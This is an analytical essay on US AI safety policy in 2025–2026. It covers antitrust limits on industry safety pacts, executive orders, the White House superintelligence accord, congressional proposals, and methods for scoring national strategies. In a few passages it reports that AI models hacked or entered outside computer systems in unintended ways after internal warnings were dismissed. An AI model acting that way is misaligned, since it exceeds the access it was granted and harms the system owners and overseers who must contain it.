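Competition law may hinder such a plan, because American and European law both forbid agreements between competitors that restrict competition. Companies can usually defend sharing test methods or warnings about attacks, provided they don't also exchange prices or launch plans. An agreement to delay training or hold back products is much riskier because, like a cartel, it limits what customers can buy.

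A safety motive may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument, holding that Congress had decided in favour of competition and that an industry could not overrule that decision on the grounds that competition was dangerous. AI companies would be making a similar argument, although their agreement would concern the pace of development instead of price.

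Antitrust authorities have reason to be suspicious of technical cooperation. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had used technical meetings to agree not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers could agree on a weak safety standard and promise not to exceed it. Developers who want to cooperate on safety could ask the US Department of Justice for its view of a plan before adopting it, or Congress could exempt agreements on safety testing and pauses from antitrust law. Any exemption should let companies exceed the common standard and require a government observer at their meetings.

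## Does the United States have a single strategy?

The United States has a strategy for leading the world in AI, but no single strategy for preventing the harm AI may cause. Between July 2025 and December 2026 the Trump administration added safety and security measures one at a time, several of them in response to a new model or an incident. Nearly all are voluntary for developers, and some conflict with one another.

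### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

The nearest thing to a national strategy is *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in a database of AI policies, reproduces the text. The plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Safety has no pillar of its own, but the plan includes these recommendations:

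- DARPA, the military's research agency, should run a programme on interpretability (working out why a model produces a particular output), control of AI systems and resistance to attack.
- NIST and CAISI should publish guidelines that help federal agencies evaluate AI systems, and CAISI should hold meetings on evaluation at least twice a year.
- The Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies should help developers protect their work from hackers and disloyal staff.
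- Defence and intelligence officials should write standards, with NIST, for data centres that can withstand the most capable states.
- Homeland Security should set up a centre where operators of critical infrastructure can share information about threats to AI.
- NIST and CAISI should work with industry to bring AI into the standards that incident-response teams follow.

The White House plan names a lead agency for most of its recommendations, unlike Canada's strategy. But it has no budget and hardly any deadlines. CAISI has a part in about a dozen recommendations, from studying foreign AI projects to checking Chinese models for Communist Party talking points, but the plan does not say how many staff CAISI would need.

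The plan also places no safety duties on developers. The White House wrote that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The plan's main reason for funding interpretability research was that the armed forces can't safely rely on systems whose behaviour nobody can predict. This is a sound reason, but it concerns what the government buys, not how companies test their own models.

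### The December 2025 order on state laws

In the action plan, the White House wanted agencies to limit AI funding for states with "burdensome" AI rules, while leaving states free to pass "prudent" ones. In December 2025 Trump went further with an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. In it, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them.

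A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. Congress has to override it or a court has to strike it down, so the administration turned to litigation. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Pillsbury also describes a bipartisan draft bill from early June 2026 that would have created a federal framework and temporarily overridden some state laws.

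That draft combined national rules with limits on state laws, which the December order had separated. A single national rulebook has advantages for developers, but in December none existed for frontier models. If the challenges to state laws had succeeded quickly, they would have removed the only American safety duties on frontier developers, such as those in California, before Congress had agreed on any others.

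### Testing agreements and Executive Order 14409

CAISI reached testing agreements with developers in May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It had already signed such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, under its earlier name. Participation remained voluntary, and the agreements seemed to cover only models headed for public release.

Officials were also considering a larger scheme. A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* describes months of reported debate between officials who feared AI-assisted cyberattacks and others who did not want to slow the industry. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), a draft order would have asked developers to give the government their models most capable of hacking up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but refused hours beforehand. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence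 Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that his adviser David Sacks had raised concerns. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (binarybreakaway, 2026) quotes Trump as saying he did not want to "get in the way of" America's lead in AI.

On 2 June he privately signed a shorter version, published in the Federal Register as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places it in a series of orders on AI and cybersecurity. Most of the order's provisions concern hacking, including a requirement that agencies strengthen their own systems. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, it also creates a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, gives state and local authorities better access to defensive tools, and tells the attorney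 general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

Under the best-known provision, officials have until 1 August to design a voluntary review of "covered frontier models". These are models with particularly advanced hacking abilities, so a model dangerous in biology but mediocre at hacking could fall outside the review. Developers would give the government access for up to 30 days, close to the five weeks outside evaluators used to have.

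Two law firms describe the end of those 30 days differently. A&O Shearman puts it at the developer's release of the model to other "trusted partners", whereas Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* puts it at deployment. The difference matters for a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners without releasing it to the public.

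The order explicitly disclaims any power to require a licence or prior approval for an AI model, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. A developer could therefore decline the review, or take part and then ignore the result. The administration finished the framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it, so the public can't see what a review involves or how officials respond to a bad result.

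### Two costs of an unsettled process

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Within days the government told the company to cut off access, citing national security, and placed temporary export controls on its models. Two leading models, including Fable 5, were unavailable for 18 days.

This did not strictly contradict Executive Order 14409, since the government has powers under other laws. But a developer that had read the order a week earlier had good reason to think the government would not stop it from selling a model. The voluntary review might have let officials raise their concerns before the launch, but its framework was not due for another seven weeks.

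Anthropic lost 18 days of sales. Customers who had just moved their work to Fable 5 had to find a substitute, adapt their software to it, and then decide whether to switch back. The loss may have been worthwhile if the danger was serious, but nobody outside the government can tell whether it was. Anthropic complained that officials had shown it almost none of their evidence, and the public saw no more. A settled process would have included a test agreed in advance, a named official to make the decision, written reasons and a way to appeal.

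In the second case, a White House request in the autumn cut off Britain's AI Security Institute from new American models for 17 days. A cutoff that long would take almost half the time of testers who had five weeks before a launch, and testers who had only five days could not test the model before it launched.

The United States also lost something, because the British institute had produced some of the best public evidence on Mythos Preview's hacking ability. American officials may have had a good reason to go first, such as keeping a dangerous finding secret until someone could fix it. But because they had not published their review framework, the companies' customers and America's allies could not tell whether the request followed a rule or how long a future delay might last.

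### The dispute over CAISI's findings

CAISI was also reportedly told to stop publishing its findings. If that is true, the instruction is hard to reconcile with the AI Action Plan, in which the White House asked the centre to publish evaluations of Chinese models "as appropriate" and to help agencies learn from one another's tests.

There are good reasons to keep some results secret. A detailed report on how a model attacked a network could help criminals, and developers may share less with testers if their commercial secrets could become public. These reasons justify redacting a report, as METR and the companies do, but not withholding all of it.

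A ban on publication would also weaken the voluntary system, because developers are free to ignore a bad result and publicity is one of the few things that might change their minds. Congress needs the findings too, to decide whether to make the tests compulsory.

### What Congress has proposed

In September, Senate negotiators tried and failed to pass legislation requiring reviews of advanced models. Their draft was always likely to face opposition, because the administration opposed new regulation and many safety campaigners wanted to keep the state laws that the draft would have overridden.

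Members of Congress have made other proposals, but by early December no general law on frontier safety had passed. They give the main job to quite different bodies:

| Proposal | What it would do | Who would have the main role |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Require developers to join a testing programme before deployment | The Department of Energy |
| September Senate draft | Allow the government to block unsafe models and override state laws | The federal government |
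| FRONTIER Act | Require the largest developers to retain an independent verifier | Private verifiers licensed by a federal official |
| House draft on liability, October | Make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers | The courts |

A future law could combine several of these. A verifier could check a company's safeguards while the Department of Energy tested its models, and courts could deal with harm that both had missed. But somebody would have to decide whose judgement prevailed when the verifier and the department disagreed. Senators Cantwell and Rounds asked the White House in October for a coordinated national response, which implies that the country did not already have one.

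### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip company Nvidia. The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Its heading is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the wording. Each company is to set up four layers of control:

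1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal check.** A separate team makes sure that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
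3. **An outside check.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the same controls are working.
4. **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of checkers, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The wording about unintended hacking reflects that summer's incidents. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed such cases, and by September Anthropic had reported its fourth.

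Banks use a similar arrangement, in which one group of staff takes risks, others check them, and auditors report to the board. This arrangement would address a weakness in AI companies, since most of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored contained nothing on internal audit. At OpenAI, a team responsible for checking that warnings reached the right people might have acted on the signs of trouble in May, before the July attack, and a board committee would have had the right to ask about them.

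The signatories wrote that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they were committed to the steps in any case. This weakens one possible objection to future legislation, though it does not oblige Trump to propose or sign a law. A company that has called outside audits "critical" can hardly claim later that they are impractical.

The accord leaves out most of what would make the four layers dependable. It has no deadline for setting them up, no penalty for failing to do so, and no role for CAISI. Auditors need no particular qualifications and do not have to publish their findings. The accord doesn't require a company to test a model before release, to stop work if the model proves too dangerous, or to tell the government or victims about an incident.

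The outside auditor's task is also narrow, because the auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended" and the company decides what is intended. A company that planned to check one conversation in a thousand, and reliably did, could pass the audit while missing nearly everything that mattered. The accord has no common scale of danger that the auditor could use to judge how much monitoring is enough.

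Important companies are missing from the six signatories, including Microsoft, which signed the Paris declaration on AI safety six weeks later, and all Chinese developers. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, which could eventually fill some of the gaps. But the president's signature doesn't exempt those meetings from competition law, so the companies would still need legal advice before agreeing, for example, to delay a model together.

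### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, five days after the accord, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The American Bazaar's *Trump creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to coordinate US AI strategy* (2026) names three co-leaders: Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defence and treasury secretaries and Sacks as members.

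The force reports to Trump and to Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) says it is meant to coordinate federal work so that America keeps its lead and AI improves people's lives. The force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies.

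Together, the members have enough authority to settle most disputes among agencies, which no earlier measure had provided a way to do. However, the published lists of members omit the commerce secretary, whose department houses the testing centre, and the energy secretary, whose laboratories would run the tests under several proposals in Congress. The lists may be incomplete, but if they are not, the people who know most about testing would have to persuade the force from outside.

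The force must report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibility for them. Counting from the announcement, the report is due on 1 February 2027. This assignment is strong evidence that the United States did not yet have a single plan for safety, because such a plan would already specify the government's responsibilities.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* describes the task force as the government's way of carrying out the accord. Its author, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expects Clayton to let the companies create a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes rules for its own members. Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises such a body for American stockbrokers.

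Nguyen thinks nobody will trust the six companies if they alone define safety and judge their own results. He recommends that a national laboratory or a similar research centre help choose what to measure, and that public interest groups, hospitals and financial firms join the new body. He also wants the force to agree with the companies on how to report serious incidents. The White House's action plan had recommended work on incident response in July 2025. Nguyen was still asking for reporting procedures 15 months later, which suggests that the plan's recommendations were slow to be put into practice.

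### The case for voluntary controls

Trump has opposed efforts to slow AI development, and his administration's main argument is that restrictions could give China an advantage. If the most capable models came from a government hostile to the United States, careful American rules might protect nobody. Officials also worry that large companies would shape complicated regulations to keep out smaller rivals.

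Voluntary measures are also quick to introduce. The administration obtained six signatures within ten weeks of OpenAI's admission about the Hugging Face attack, while the Senate's negotiations failed. A short agreement can also change as the technology does. Trump compared the accord to "a constitution" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In an analysis for BGR, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance called the voluntary review in Executive Order 14409 a workable starting point.

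The argument about China is strongest against rules that would halt development and much weaker against a short review. IAPS put Chinese developers seven to eight months behind the frontier. Even if a 30-day review stopped all progress, it would use up only about an eighth of that lead, and the 90 days in the draft that Trump rejected about two-fifths. The actual loss would be smaller because a company can train its next model while officials examine the current one. The delays also would not add up, because a company that released every model 30 days late would always be 30 days behind schedule.

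The argument about speed is also only partly convincing. The companies signed the accord quickly, but it sets no deadline, so they could take years to do what it describes.

### Critics in both parties

Republicans and Democrats have both argued for binding rules. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill has a sponsor from each party, and its daily fines imply that the two senators do not expect every company to volunteer. In September, a coalition that included conservative and progressive groups wrote to the Senate calling for binding standards. The accord does not address Senator Kelly's objection that each developer judges the danger of its own models.

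CGTN (2026) reports that Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed Executive Order 14409 as a step in the right direction but said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough". He wanted the government to be able to block any model that posed an unacceptable risk to national security. In June the government showed that it could already make a company withdraw a model, but it lacked a public standard for deciding when to do so. Such a standard would protect developers from arbitrary decisions and the public from dangerous models.

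The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Amodei, one of the signatories, seemed to agree that more was needed, telling reporters that the accord was only "a start". On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If this is right, a company can fail to act even when its staff notice a problem. The accord's board committee might help, but its members would still owe their positions to the company.

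### After the midterm elections

In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, and they take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, from the publication Transformer, is more cautious about what voters wanted, because AI seemed to decide few races outside some local contests and ballot measures. It still judges that strong AI legislation has become much more likely.

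Trump would have to sign any such law, unless two-thirds of both houses voted to override a veto. His position is unclear. Reuters reported in early November that he did not "mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that his government opposed robust regulation. A law that required outside audits but let companies launch on time might be consistent with both statements. A law that let the government block models probably would not be, although his administration used such a power in June.

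Federal agencies have continued to act separately. In October the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in a consumer protection investigation, according to CBS News. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. Ferguson therefore helps to lead a task force that relies on the companies' cooperation while his agency investigates two of them. His two roles could support each other, because American law forbids companies to deceive consumers and the FTC has often pursued firms that broke public promises. A company that falsely claimed to have set up the accord's four layers might face legal as well as moral consequences.

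The National Security Agency has also intervened. According to Digg's summary, the *New York Times* reported in early December that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. In their joint statement on 5 December, the companies announced restrictions on access to their findings, but no pause. Soon after the Super Intelligence Force reports in February, Congress will have a chance to decide which agency should make such requests and whether a company may refuse them.

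## What separates a comprehensive strategy from a set of guidelines?

A government can adopt dozens of AI measures without having a strategy. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists 94 government-wide requirements for US federal agencies' use of AI and ten executive bodies that help oversee that use. One of the requirements is to publish an AI strategy. An agency could meet all 94 and still not know which matters most or who decides when two conflict.

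### Coverage and coherence

Coverage is how much of the problem a document deals with. A plan for AI safety should cover accidents, misuse and systems that act against their operators' intentions. It should cover a model's training, internal use, release and use after release. It should also apply to everyone whose conduct matters, including developers, their customers and the government's own agencies.

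Coherence is how well the measures fit together into a plan that someone can carry out. A coherent plan has priorities, a named owner for each measure, funding, dates, a way to measure success, consequences for those who don't comply, and a review that can change the plan.

A document can have either quality without the other. China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers a wide range of risks and actors, but nobody has to follow it. A one-page plan for a national institute to test every frontier model before release, with a start date, staff and a budget, would be coherent. But even if the institute carried it out perfectly, the plan wouldn't protect developers' model weights from theft.

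Guidelines tend to be better at coverage than coherence, because adding another risk takes only a paragraph. Specifying who is responsible or how much money will be spent is harder, because an official has to accept the responsibility or give up the money. Coherence is therefore a better sign than coverage that a government has made real decisions.

### The six characteristics used by GAO

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration published seven national strategies on terrorism and homeland security. Neither Congress nor the White House required all such strategies to cover the same points, and GAO found no generally accepted list of what they should contain. *Combating Terrorism* (Yim, 2004), testimony to a congressional subcommittee, explains that GAO's staff compiled their own list of characteristics from legislation, writing on strategic planning, White House budget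 guidance, the advice of national commissions and earlier audits. The last three columns of this table show how many of the seven strategies addressed each characteristic.

| Characteristic | What the strategy should explain | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, scope and methodology | Why it exists, what it covers and how officials wrote it | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Problem definition and risk assessment | What the threat is and how serious it is | 4 | 1 | 2 |
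| Goals, activities and performance measures | What it should achieve, by what steps, and how to measure progress | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Resources, investments and risk management | What it will cost and where the money will reduce risk most | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Roles, responsibilities and coordination | Who does what, and who leads | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Integration and implementation | How it fits with other strategies and with more detailed plans | 0 | 6 | 1 |

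GAO rated a characteristic as fully addressed if a strategy mentioned every element of it, even without much detail. Even by this generous standard, GAO gave that rating in only seven of its 42 judgements. The strategies had goals and lists of activities but generally lacked priorities, milestones and measures of performance. Yim accepted that some work had been so urgent that even general statements were useful, and that a national strategy is only a starting point for more detailed plans.

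GAO's *Influenza Pandemic* applies the same six characteristics beyond terrorism, to the government's plans for a flu pandemic. For AI, GAO used a closely related set. *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compares nine Department of Defense strategies and plans with seven elements of a comprehensive strategy and three internal control principles, which concern ethics, workforce and risk.

All nine documents fully set out their goals, and seven fully set out roles and responsibilities. Only one fully described its activities, milestones and performance measures. None fully covered the resources required, the risks of adopting AI, or outside events that could prevent success. These were plans for using AI in the armed forces, so the results are weak evidence of how well the government protects the public from AI. But none of the seven terrorism strategies from 18 years earlier fully covered resources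 either. One likely reason is that the officials who write a strategy rarely control the budget.

### Three scoring methods from 2026

GAO's characteristics mostly measure a plan's coherence and do not specify which AI risks it should cover. Three publications from 2026 contain more detailed methods. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) proposes a way to score all of a country's official AI policies together. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler et al., 2026) presents software that estimates which goals a policy text emphasises. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assesses how ready 24 countries are for the risks of frontier AI.

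| | Prabhakar and colleagues | Carvão and colleagues | World Internet Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they assess | A country's laws, strategies, guidance and budgets at a fixed date | The text of a single bill, order or standard | Public evidence of rules, institutions and official action |
| Criteria | 25, in five categories | 31, in five policy areas | 22, in six groups, based on 130 yes-or-no facts |
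| Weights | 20% for each category, shared equally within it | Different for each criterion | None |
| Check on reliability | Agreement between independent scorers, not yet measured | Comparison with experts' labels and with commercial AI models | Review of the evidence by researchers |
| Main result | An example on legal force, but no full country scores | 73 of 91 texts scored highest in the expected area | Countries are stronger on institutions than on testing and accountability |

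Prabhakar and colleagues score countries in five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights, and social and economic benefit. On each point, a country gets 1 if a proper search finds no relevant provision, 3 if there is a concrete but incomplete one, and 5 if the provisions specify in detail who must do what and how. The scorer must cite the text supporting each score.

The team scores a rule's detail separately from its legal force. On legal force, the European Union's AI Act and South Korea's AI Basic Act would each get 5, and Singapore's main governance framework would get 2 because it is voluntary. Singapore could still score higher on detail, since official guidance sometimes describes a practice more clearly than a statute does. Scoring the two separately helps distinguish guidelines from strategies, because a long and careful document can look more binding than it is.

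The software built by Carvão and colleagues instead cuts a text into 200-word passages, converts the passages and the criteria into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and calculates how similar each passage is to each criterion. Each criterion gets the score of the passage that matches it best. In the safety area, testing counts for 25% of the score. Incident reporting, cybersecurity and human oversight count for 15% each, and whistleblower protection, outside audits and physical safety for 10% each. The team interviewed 24 experts about the criteria, and one suggested adding enforcement to every area.

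That suggestion points to the instrument's main limit, that it detects topics rather than obligations. A bill that exempted developers from testing could score about as well on testing as a bill that required it. One good paragraph can also determine the score for a criterion, even if the rest of the document has little to do with it. Readers can therefore use the software to find out quickly what a bill is about, but not to distinguish a strategy from a set of guidelines.

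The World Internet Conference assigns each country a tier on each indicator, from D up to A and then S, the highest. To reach A or S for control over deployment, for instance, a country needs a way to suspend or withdraw an AI system, and an authority must have suspended, withdrawn or restricted one since 2024. About a fifth of the 24 countries reached A or S on that indicator, compared with about two-thirds for setting and updating standards and about a quarter for reporting incidents and near misses.

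Requiring evidence of action is better than reading the rules alone. But the American order that withdrew Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 would presumably count as evidence of readiness, even though the government had no public standard for issuing it.

### How reliable are the scores?

A score is useful only if another careful person would give a similar one. Prabhakar and colleagues want two people to score a country separately, then calculate their agreement before discussing it. They recommend a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, a statistic that allows for agreement by chance. In its simplest form:

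kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two scorers agree on 80% of items and would have agreed on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement. The weighted form treats scores of 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 1 and 5. The team had not yet run this check when it published the framework, so a difference of a few tenths between two countries' scores would mean little.

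Carvão and colleagues' best-known figure is that their software scored 73 of 91 texts highest in the expected area. This was an easy test, because the team had also used those 91 texts to develop the criteria. The 20 texts chosen as examples of safety policy scored slightly higher on average for national security (54.7 out of 100) than for safety (53.3). The researchers see this as real overlap, because cybersecurity belongs to both areas. When they tried the software on 883 other American documents, its results differed from those of two commercial models mainly over whether a document was about safety or national security, which people also find hard to decide.

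The team also asked six commercial models, which newer ones have since replaced, to score some of the texts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro gave the European Union's Digital Markets Act 100 for competition policy and 2.5 for industrial policy, while the team's software gave it about 50 and 39. The team prefers its software's scores because they reflect secondary themes. But there are no independently correct scores to compare them with, so the test can't establish which method is more accurate.

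For the 24-country assessment, researchers reviewed the evidence behind each judgement, but the account of their methods includes no agreement rate. The writing group came from Chinese institutions, and China is one of the countries assessed. The potential for bias is limited because the group published no national totals or rankings, and because critics can check a country's result against the published conditions for the tiers.

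### What an average can hide

Suppose a country's safety plan gets 5 out of 5 in four equally important categories and 1 in a fifth. Its average is:

(5 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 1) ÷ 5 = 4.2

If a country's AI safety strategy scores 5 in four areas and 1 in enforcement, it averages 4.2, even though companies can ignore most of what earned the 5s. A strategy with four 4s and a 5 would have the same average and might work well.

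Enforcement would count for even less under the default weights of Prabhakar and colleagues. It is one of six criteria in a category worth 20%, so it makes up only 3.3% of the total, compared with 4% for economic growth. A country that scored 1 for enforceability and 5 for everything else would get 4.87 overall. The team is aware of the problem and advises readers to start with the category results and the evidence behind them.

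Other formulas also have faults. Multiplying the five scores and taking the fifth root lowers the result more for low scores, but still gives the first country about 3.6. Using only the lowest score gives it 1, which shows the gap, but a country with 1 in every category would get the same result.

Averaging scores is reasonable for coverage, because a plan that deals with hacking and biological weapons is better than one that deals only with hacking, even if both ignore fraud. For coherence, the lowest score is more informative than the average, because the elements of coherence depend on one another. An agency with a deadline but no staff will miss the deadline, and a fine will not deter anyone if no official has the power to impose it.

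### One test for the accord and Canada's strategy

The test below has nine criteria, three for coverage and six for coherence. "Yes" means that the document meets the criterion for its main safety measures, "partly" that it does so for only some of them or leaves important gaps, and "no" that it barely addresses the criterion. Measures of success and review share a row because a review needs measures to compare results against. To count as a comprehensive strategy, a document must score at least "partly" on every coherence criterion and must cover or explicitly exclude each main part of the problem.

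| Criterion | White House accord | Canada's AI for All |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Yes. It covers cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that behave in unintended ways. | Partly. It deals with privacy, harmful content and cyber threats, but leaves other frontier risks mostly to an institute's research. |
| Stages of a model's life | Partly. Controls apply in training and deployment, but no test is compulsory before release. | Partly. The institute will evaluate models, but developers have no duties during training or internal use. |
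| Actors | Partly. Six companies signed, but the federal testing centre has no role. | Partly. The institute has a clear role, but frontier companies can choose whether to cooperate. |
| Priorities | No. It sets no level of danger at which safety comes before a launch. | Partly. Protection is the first of six pillars, but growth gets far more money. |
| Named owners | Yes. Managers, a separate internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee each have a task. | Partly. The institute has its tasks, but many other promises name no minister or agency. |
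| Money | No. Each company decides what to spend. | Partly. The institute gets C$50 million, the only sum for safety. |
| Dates | No. The companies can take as long as they like. | No. None of the safety measures has a deadline. |
| Measures of success and review | Partly. Auditors and boards will check the controls, but each company defines what the controls should achieve. | No. The measurable targets are for adoption and jobs. |
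| Enforcement | No. Breaking the accord carries no penalty of its own. | No. Frontier developers have no safety duties to enforce. |

Neither document passes. If "yes" counts as 2 and "partly" as 1, the accord scores 7 out of 18 and Canada's strategy 6, but the difference isn't meaningful. Another reader might give the accord only "partly" for owners, since each company chooses its own auditor, and the totals would then be equal. It matters more that both lack dates and enforcement, which would create consequences for delay or refusal.

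Canada's government could fill most of its gaps without a new law by publishing an implementation plan that gives each promise a minister, a date and a target. The accord's signatories could easily add dates, but they would need a contract or a law to give an outsider power over them. The test is a little strict for such a short document, but it is fair when someone presents the accord as the country's safety plan.

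A scorer has to judge the safety measures separately from the rest of the document. Someone who scored Canada's strategy as a whole would find money, dates and targets for growth, and might conclude that the safety measures had them too.

### Stating what a plan leaves out

No plan can cover everything, so even a comprehensive one has to state its limits, as *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) does. A group of experts wrote it between May and September without money or direction from any government, EU institution or company. It has one part for senior policymakers and another with details for their staff. Its main theme is that Europe needs guaranteed access to frontier AI, and it concentrates on foreign models because developing European ones would be extremely expensive. It also covers economic strength, protection from shocks caused by AI, and public institutions.

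The experts then list important subjects they left out, including military AI, how to support the adoption of AI, its effects on the environment, education and child safety, and how to distribute the gains. Readers can see that the strategy will not settle how European armies should use AI, and can look for a plan that does. An unstated gap is more dangerous because people may assume that someone has dealt with it. For example, Mahmood's "comprehensive" American strategy barely mentions accidents.

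If a government left military AI out of its safety strategy, it would still have to name the ministry responsible and make sure that ministry had a plan, because stating an exclusion does not deal with the excluded subject. The European experts have no authority to do this, and their work is not binding. An exclusion should therefore count in a government's favour only if another body has accepted responsibility for the subject.

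The group was equally open about how it reached its conclusions. Experts from industry could comment on drafts, but they had no vote or veto, and an editor settled disagreements about content. A minister who adopts one of the strategy's recommendations therefore can't assume that every contributor supports it. GAO's criterion on purpose, scope and methodology exists partly so that readers know whose judgement they are relying on.

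### What a score cannot show

A score based on documents doesn't measure whether anyone carries out the plan, and that is its most important gap. In 2022, GAO found that seven of the nine Pentagon documents fully covered roles and responsibilities. It also recommended clearer guidance on who should do what when parts of the department work together on AI. According to GAO's follow-up, officials expected to publish a charter by October 2024 and then a directive defining those roles. The department published the charter in November but still had not published the directive by August 2025, when it reorganised the office responsible for the directive.

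GAO has closed the other six recommendations as implemented, but some of them only called for more documents. For example, it had asked for indicators of how well AI projects perform, and it accepted guidance on how the department would develop and assess them. This is progress in planning, but it does not show that any project performed better or that the department stopped one that performed badly.

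Scores based on documents also favour governments that put their policies in writing. Prabhakar and colleagues acknowledge that their method may underrate a public body that works well without detailed published rules. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no legal power over developers, is a plausible example. Conversely, such scores can overrate a well-drafted law that nobody enforces.

Secrecy can also distort the scores. In the 24-country assessment, "no" means only that researchers found no evidence in the sources they searched, so a country that publishes little may look worse than it is. Prabhakar and colleagues instead mark such items "not scorable" and leave them out of the average. This is fairer to a country whose documents are hard to find or translate, but it could give too high a score to a government that hides its rules. The unpublished American framework for voluntary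 model reviews, for example, would mostly drop out of the score instead of lowering it. The team partly addresses this by requiring scorers to report the share of items they could assess.

Which laws are included can also change the result. Prabhakar and colleagues normally exclude state laws from a national score, which would leave California's SB 53 and its safety duties out of the American total. The World Internet Conference counts state laws and notes where they apply. Either choice is defensible, but a reader who didn't know which had been made could badly misjudge the United States.

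An accurate score can suddenly go out of date. Executive Order 14110, for example, would have scored well for naming owners and setting dates until Donald Trump cancelled it. Prabhakar and colleagues therefore date every score and recommend a new assessment every year and after any major change.

An auditor could learn more about whether a plan is working by recording the responsible body and the date for each measure, then checking after that date whether the body had done the work. GAO could tell that the Pentagon's charter was late because officials had said when to expect it. Nobody could tell whether the safety measures in Canada's strategy are late, since none of them has a date.

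## Is a comprehensive strategy the right aim?

A government could meet all nine criteria in that test and still have chosen the wrong goal. Some people who take the dangers of AI seriously would rather act one step at a time, or rely on existing laws, the industry itself or stronger public defences. Others think standards and audits will never be enough, and want to stop or limit development.

### The case for one plan

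Supporters of a comprehensive strategy argue that standards, audits and enforcement depend on one another, so a government that adopts only one may achieve very little.

Gaps can also move a risk instead of reducing it. Vinh Nguyen points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* that however much American developers slow down, other organisations keep turning to open-weight models, mostly Chinese, for important decisions. Similarly, rules that cover only public release miss the models that companies use internally.

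Companies also want to know the rules before they invest. According to Lawfare, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 in June, the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI, and informal negotiations ended both restrictions. Neither the developers nor, it seems, the government thought this improvised approach was working.

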